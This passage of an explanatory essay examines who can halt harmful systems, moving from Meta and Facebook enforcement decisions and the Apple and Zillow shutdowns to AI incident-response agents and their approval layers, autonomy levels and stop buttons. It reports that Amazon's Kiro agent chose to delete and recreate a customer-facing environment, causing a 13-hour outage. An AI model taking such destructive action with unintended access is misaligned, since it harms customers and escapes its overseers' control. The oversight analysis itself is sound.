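Executives can also restrict a halt before anyone proposes it. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and pointed out that the allowance also had to cover honest advertisers whom Meta blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

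If staff did treat the $135 million as a limit, it worked like an error budget in reverse, because it would have stopped further action to protect users once the company had lost that much money. The sum was also small for the problem, at less than 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion that an earlier document estimated Meta earned every six months from just the scam advertisements with a high legal risk.

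Meta also banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent probability of fraud. If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, that threshold would make sense only if banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as harmful as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 divided by 0.05). But Meta could also charge likely scammers more for their advertisements. Stone said tests of these higher charges showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

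In a second article, Horwitz and Tham describe a team that fought banned advertising from China. In the second half of 2024, the team cut scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

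In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 advertising accounts had brought in $28 million from banned advertisements in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind the accounts, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing a few accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth, whose targets the closures would hurt, would not object. The team knew which accounts were breaking the rules, and it sought this agreement without an executive having overruled it. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

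### Emergency settings at Facebook

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) prepared emergency settings, which staff called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of dangerous content. Some froze comments on certain group posts or stopped groups from adopting names that challenged the election result, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

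Facebook reversed as many as 22 of the measures after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Frances Haugen, a former employee who disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents, said the company did so "to prioritize growth over safety". In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Facebook instead said it had turned some measures off gradually as warning signs, such as reports of harmful posts, returned to earlier levels, and had kept many of them until the new president took office.

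On 6 January 2021, rioters began entering the US Capitol just after 2 pm Eastern time. Facebook users were reporting posts for inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. Managers approved several more restrictions at emergency meetings later that day, according to Fortune (2021). They could act that quickly because engineers had built the settings in advance, whereas the company's later ranking failure took five months to end. But managers still had to meet first. The restrictions might have taken effect sooner if Facebook had decided beforehand that a given rate of reports would switch them back on.

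Haugen's explanation and Facebook's could both be partly true, since a fall in reports would have given managers a good reason to remove measures that also slowed growth. Knowing when each measure was live would help settle the matter. A leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack gives these dates for twelve measures, according to Tech Policy Press (2024).

### Two firms that stopped

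In December 2024, an Apple feature that used AI to summarise iPhone notifications turned a BBC alert into a false headline, which told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. That brought more criticism, and Apple then disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for others (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*).

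Apple announced on 16 January 2025 that it was suspending its AI news summaries, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Willison had written about the false headline 33 days earlier, in *14th December 2024* (2024). An unnamed spokesperson made the announcement, so outsiders don't know who gave the order. Only developers testing a new version of Apple's software got the change at once, and other users had to wait for a later update. Willison understood that a small model on each phone wrote the summaries, which may be why Apple didn't turn them off from a central server.

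Zillow, an American property website, went much further on 2 November 2021, when it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought homes to resell, using an algorithm to help set the prices it paid. In the third quarter the business had bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032, and lost about $304 million, according to Michigan Public (2021). That was about $3.3 million a day. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the difficulty of forecasting prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs. About two weeks earlier it had paused buying but blamed a backlog of renovations and other work (Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*).

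Zillow's first warning is harder to date. Investors suing the company allege that it missed its buying targets in June 2021 because the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. If that was the first warning, Zillow took about four months to pause and five to close the business. But underestimating prices leads to offers that are too low, and Zillow ended up paying too much.

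The investors blame a programme called Project Ketchup, which they say was meant to speed up buying. It made blanket adjustments to a pricing process that had relied on the algorithm and human analysts, according to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). If the investors are right, people pursuing a growth target overrode the pricing process, and the algorithm was only part of the problem. A court has yet to decide whether they are right, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027.

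Neither Apple nor Zillow gave up a large profit by stopping. Apple's summaries were an optional extra on phones people had already bought, and Zillow Offers was losing money. These cases show that senior managers can halt an AI feature or a whole line of business, but they are weak evidence that managers would halt one that was earning well.

### Senior or local control

The best argument for senior control is that a halt can affect teams the engineer knows little about, which also supports GitLab's restriction on rollbacks. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to centralise decisions that have large effects on other divisions, and to delegate those that mainly concern the people making them. When Zillow Offers closed, many employees lost their jobs and the company still had thousands of homes to sell. An engineer watching the pricing model could not have weighed all of those effects. Executives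 may also recognise a false alarm by comparing reports from several teams.

The argument for local control is that waiting for an executive prolongs the harm. The earlier example of a shop that earns $1,000 a minute can be used to compare local and executive control. A fault in the shop's new ranking model costs $50 a minute and running the old model costs $30, so each minute's delay in rolling back a faulty model costs a net $20. Suppose that half of all alarms are false, and that rolling back on a false alarm leaves the old model running needlessly for 100 minutes, which costs $3,000. Suppose also that an executive never makes a mistake but takes T minutes to decide, while an engineer rolls back at every alarm.

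In ten alarms, the engineer's five mistakes cost $15,000. The executive's delay costs $20 a minute in each of the five real incidents, or $100 a minute in total. The engineer is the better choice if the executive takes longer than 150 minutes. If the managers value the harm to users at a further $250 a minute, delay costs a net $270 a minute in each real incident, and the break-even time falls to about 11 minutes. Few firms could reliably reach an executive at night, explain the problem and get a decision that quickly.

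The calculation favours the executive because it assumes perfect judgement. An executive whose bonus or reputation depends on revenue may count the $50 and ignore the $250. Dischler's email mentions sales quotas, the share price and staff morale, all of which a missed target would hurt. Executives may also trust figures more than unease, as when OpenAI launched its sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts. Engineers are biased too. They don't have to explain a bad quarter to investors, and they may halt too readily if they are held responsible only for outages.

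Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without approval and a superior can later review and reverse the decision. Because a reversal has drawbacks, the superior steps in only when a lot is at stake. Under this arrangement, an engineer could halt the system at once and an executive could restart it. The executive would have to record a reason and accept responsibility, much as PagerDuty's rules require of anyone who takes over command.

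Under this arrangement, Cruise's safety staff could have grounded the fleet, and the cars would have stayed off the road until Vogt ordered them back. He might have done so within the hour, but he would have been deciding whether the evidence showed that the cars were safe enough to drive, rather than whether it was strong enough to stop them. This works for halts that a company can easily undo, such as disabling a ranking model that has a good fallback. It would not suit closing a business, because the employees and customers who leave may not come back.

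### How these cases became public

Most of these decisions became public through leaks or court cases. Haugen disclosed Facebook's papers, Reuters obtained Meta's, government lawyers used Google's emails at trial, and Zillow's investors sued. Cruise commissioned its investigation after a regulator suspended its permit. When an engineer switches off a profitable model and her manager approves, a leak or lawsuit is unlikely. The cases therefore overrepresent disputes and late halts, and they can't show how often executives overrule engineers.

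Selection also affects what each case shows. Lawyers choose emails that support their side, and Google's were published with the key percentages and dollar amounts blacked out. Stone said that the documents Reuters saw gave a selective view of Meta. No trial has tested the allegations made by Zillow's critics. Cruise's report is more thorough, but the lawyers who wrote it examined what the company told regulators, and did not assess the safety of its cars. Luu, a programmer who summarised the report, says that such detailed public investigations are rare in technology, and suspects that most large technology companies would look less open than Cruise did.

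Companies could produce better evidence by counting how often managers reject a request to halt. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that people who expect a refusal may not ask. Meta's enforcement team proposed closing only a few accounts, and reportedly wanted to be sure first that growth colleagues wouldn't object. A count of refusals there might have been close to zero.

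## What changes when AI agents respond to incidents?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and take many steps towards a goal without being told each step. Several large firms now let agents respond to alerts. Gandalf at Microsoft and Conveyor at Meta follow fixed rules and can only stop or reverse a release, whereas an agent can investigate a fault and choose among many mitigations. An agent also doesn't risk a bonus or a working relationship when it acts, so it need not hesitate as Meta's enforcement team did. But people still decide which systems it can change and when it must ask for permission.

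### How Google's agent handles an alert

At Google, an agent called AI Operator responds to production alerts before an engineer does. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The agent receives the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents.
2. It tests possible causes until it settles on one, then selects a mitigation, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines.
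3. It submits the mitigation to a separate control layer, Actus, because it has no direct access to the tools that change production systems.
4. Actus turns the request into an exact plan and does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.
5. If the plan passes, Actus carries it out, in some cases only after an engineer approves, and monitors the result.
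6. The agent waits for a set time. If the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

The safety checks don't depend on the agent's reasoning. If the agent asks to move traffic, the control layer calculates whether the remaining machines have room for it, exactly as it would for a person. Moving traffic may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the busiest hour, so Actus also scores the risk at that moment. If the score is too high, Actus sends the plan to an engineer instead of letting the agent act alone.

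Engineers can read the agent's reasoning as it works and redirect it at any step. If the agent can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

AI Operator therefore diagnoses first and mitigates second, the reverse of Hilton's rule. This makes sense if diagnosis takes a few minutes, because a small D raises the threshold for rolling back first. But when the agent fails to find a cause, customers have waited through its investigation and an engineer still has to mitigate. An agent that can run several investigations at once could also roll back a suspicious release while they continue, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe AI Operator doing this.

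### Who approves and who acts

Google defines five levels of autonomy:

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Handles problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4 | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, so a person must accept its proposal. For minor incidents it works at L3 and acts alone.

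These levels follow the text of Google's paper. The paper's table differs by showing monitoring as automatic at L0, where the text describes all the work as human. The table also has a column headed "Mitigate" where the text has approval, so at L2 a person appears to mitigate while the software acts. If "Mitigate" means deciding on the mitigation, the table and text agree about who approves. A firm that copies the scheme should use the word "approve", because an engineer handling an incident at night needs to know who approves the action.

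An agent earns a higher level by matching what engineers did in past incidents that experts have checked. An answer of "roll back" fails unless it names the right program and version.

### How well agents choose

Google reports that AI reduced the time engineers took to mitigate incidents in two comparisons. In a randomised comparison, showing them an AI-generated guess at the cause cut the average time by 10 per cent. Dashboards that automatically gather relevant evidence cut it by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support. Those incidents may be the easiest to diagnose, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether the second comparison was randomised. People still decided what to do in both cases, so neither figure measures autonomous action. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google gives no success rate for it.

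CloudIR-Bench, the test by Tran and colleagues, directly measures how well models choose a mitigation, though under harder conditions. They gave language models short descriptions of real incidents at Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian, without the causes or remedies. For 125 incidents, they graded three models' answers by hand. Of 375 proposed mitigations, 97 were correct (26 per cent), and only eight of those exactly matched the mitigation actually used. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests. Google's engineers had turned off attachments and rolled back a change to a load balancer, while a model proposed finding the cause and "implementing a fix".

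GPT-4.1, the best of the three models, got 49 mitigations right but only 34 causes. So in at least 15 incidents it chose a suitable mitigation without identifying the correct cause, which fits Mace's point that engineers can end an outage without fully understanding it. The other two models did better on causes than on mitigations.

These results are weak evidence about AI Operator, because the three models are well behind the best available now and had no logs, tools or record of recent releases. A person given the same few sentences would often have to guess too. The test does show how easily a plausible answer can be useless, and why Google insists on the exact version.

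AI may help more with faults that produce no error messages, such as a bad ranking, which users often notice first. Google's Detectr reads complaints on social media, in support requests and on forums, groups those that seem to describe the same problem, and reports possible outages to the team responsible. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the effect of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total.

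### What Microsoft and Amazon allow

Microsoft sells an operations agent for its Azure cloud with two main modes. In review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, yet its documentation lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans. But a new agent has read-only permissions, so it can't change anything on its own until somebody grants it wider ones.

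In an example from Microsoft, an alert at 3:47 am reports that a program is running out of memory. The agent finds no recent release, sees that a restart solved the same problem before, and proposes restarting it again. Even in autonomous mode, the agent could not delete anything or access stored passwords and keys, because Microsoft blocks those commands. But it can run a command that grants access rights, if its own permissions allow it.

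Only people with an administrator role for the agent can approve its proposals. An on-call engineer without that role would have to wake someone who has it, much as GitLab's engineers need a release manager.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is stricter. Its Ops Agent proposes an operation and the steps to undo it, and according to AWS "nothing runs until you approve". The agent has had this ability only since August 2026. In Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a practitioner who tested it found that every change needed a new approval, and that the agent's permissions were limited to the approved operation while that operation ran. According to AWS's *Document history*, AWS added plans on 2 December that run one stage at a time and that an operator can stop or roll back.

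### When approval is worth the wait

Approval delays every correct proposal in order to catch the wrong ones. Let q be the probability that the agent's proposal is right, h the harm per minute as before, and a the minutes that approval takes. Let K be the harm if the agent carries out a wrong proposal. If the approver catches every mistake, the agent should act alone when

qha > (1 − q)K

At the invented shop, 200 payments an hour are failing. If it takes 15 minutes to wake an engineer and get an answer, the delay loses 50 payments. A needless rollback loses 53, on the earlier figures. The agent should therefore roll back without asking as long as it is right slightly more than half the time, a threshold that GPT-4.1's 39 per cent would not meet.

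If the agent proposed rebuilding the payments database, and a mistake would lose 10,000 payments, it would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Limits on an agent should therefore depend on how much damage the action could do, as Microsoft's ban on deletion does, and not only on how serious the incident is. Google lets its agent act alone on minor incidents, where waiting for a person does the least harm. Acting alone would help more in a severe incident with an easily reversed mitigation, unless the agent is also more likely to be wrong when conditions are unusual.

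Approvers miss mistakes, which strengthens the case for letting the agent act. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers who review too much AI-written code to tire and approve it without proper checks, and the same could happen to engineers who approve an agent's mitigations. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then give it autonomy for the kinds they always approve, but this advice is sound only if they checked the proposals properly before approving them.

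### Stopping the agent

Google's engineers have a "red button" for the AI agents themselves. It can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the right to act alone from all agents at once. Google intends it for catastrophic outages in which the agents might make things worse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that reliability engineers can use the button, but not whether the engineer on duty needs anyone's agreement or what happens to her if she presses it when the agents were doing no harm.

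Pausing an agent also has risks, because it might have moved only half of a service's traffic or restored an old version on only some servers. Knight Capital's losses followed from an unplanned mix of software versions across its servers. Google requires that people be able to interrupt any agent's action, but an interrupted action may not be safe to leave half finished.

An agent can also be stopped automatically. Delta Air Lines built a switch that cuts off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

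Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argues that an emergency brake isn't enough and that AI safety needs several systems working together (TechRadar's *‘In an era of times of great change’* (2026)). Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that he also thinks approving each action limits what agents are good for. Long tasks show why a brake may not be enough. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time, and a person with a stop button may not notice the bad step until after it has caused damage.

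AWS's answer is Greenlight, a product that checks each action against a company's rules and blocks any that break them. Staff write the rules in ordinary words, and the software translates them into logic. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* (2026) points out that this method guarantees that the agent obeys the translated rule, but not that the translation is right.

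### The reports about Amazon

Amazon's experience shows the importance of an AI agent's permissions. In December 2025 its engineers let an AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted by The Stack.

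Amazon replied that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The fault affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and nobody contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may partly disagree about what counts as affecting AWS.

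Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, which made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Unlike Lexmond, who lacked the access he needed, the agent had access that nobody meant it to have. Google's rule that agents must never work with their developers' standing permissions addresses this problem, and a ban on deletion like Microsoft's might have prevented the outage. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

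A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including the checkout failures of 5 March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

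Reports of new approval rules also conflict. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers must get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. If Amazon's denial and NDTV's report are both accurate, Amazon tightened the rules for all changes to those systems, not just AI-assisted ones.

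In the wiki incident, a person could have said no. But human approval adds little protection if the approver's only information comes from the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the approver then keeps formal authority while the agent has real authority.

### Where the authority goes

The best argument for letting agents act is that people often hold back because they need permission or fear blame, as the refinery workers did. An agent with permission to roll back does so as readily at 3 am as at noon, and nobody has to wake an executive or defend the decision in a performance review.

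Somebody has to set the agent's permissions, the risk score above which it must ask for approval, and the list of incidents that count as minor. These settings now determine what happens in most cases. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, describes the change as keeping people "on the loop" instead of in it, with managers defining in advance what agents may do (Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*).

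Deciding in advance what an agent may roll back gives people time to think and to consult the teams that a halt would affect. But it also makes a refusal harder to see. An executive who wants to protect a profitable ranking model no longer has to overrule an engineer during an incident. He can leave the model off the list of things the agent may roll back, and no request to roll it back will reach him. An auditor would learn more from reviewing that list than from counting how often managers overrule a halt.

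The on-call engineer would benefit from this arrangement only if she could still halt a system that the agent has left running. Otherwise, she would be watching the agent apply other people's decisions, able to stop the agent but not the faulty system.

### Losing the skill to step in

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially as AI takes over routine mitigation. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and check the agents' work instead, because Google is aiming for up to four times as much new code and can't hire four times as many people to look after it.

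AI Operator hands engineers the incidents it can't solve, which are likely to be the hardest ones. Suppose six engineers share 20 incidents a month and the agent takes over 18. Each engineer goes from handling about three a month to one every three months, and that one is an incident the agent couldn't solve. Pressing the red button in a catastrophic outage causes the same problem on a larger scale, because it returns every mitigation to people who may not have done one for months. The agent's record of its investigation will help them, but not if its reasoning went wrong early on.

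When engineers lose skill, they also lose control to the agent. Aghion and Tirole's formula for a subordinate's real authority is (1 − E)e, where E is the share of incidents the engineer, as the superior, can judge and e is the share the agent, as the subordinate, can judge. Suppose the agent can judge 80 per cent of incidents. If the engineer can also judge 80 per cent, the agent's view decides 16 per cent of them. If lack of practice reduces her share to 30 per cent, the agent's view decides 56 per cent, although she still approves every action.

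The agents also need skilled engineers. People who have handled real incidents provide their examples and the answers used to score the agents, and those examples will go out of date as Google's systems change.

Drills could preserve some of this skill, as Hilton's practice rollbacks do for releases. Google could also send a random tenth of minor incidents to engineers instead of the agent. Customers would sometimes wait a little longer, but the engineers would stay in practice and produce new examples. Comparing the two groups would also show whether an agent acting alone ends incidents sooner than a person does, which Google's paper doesn't report.
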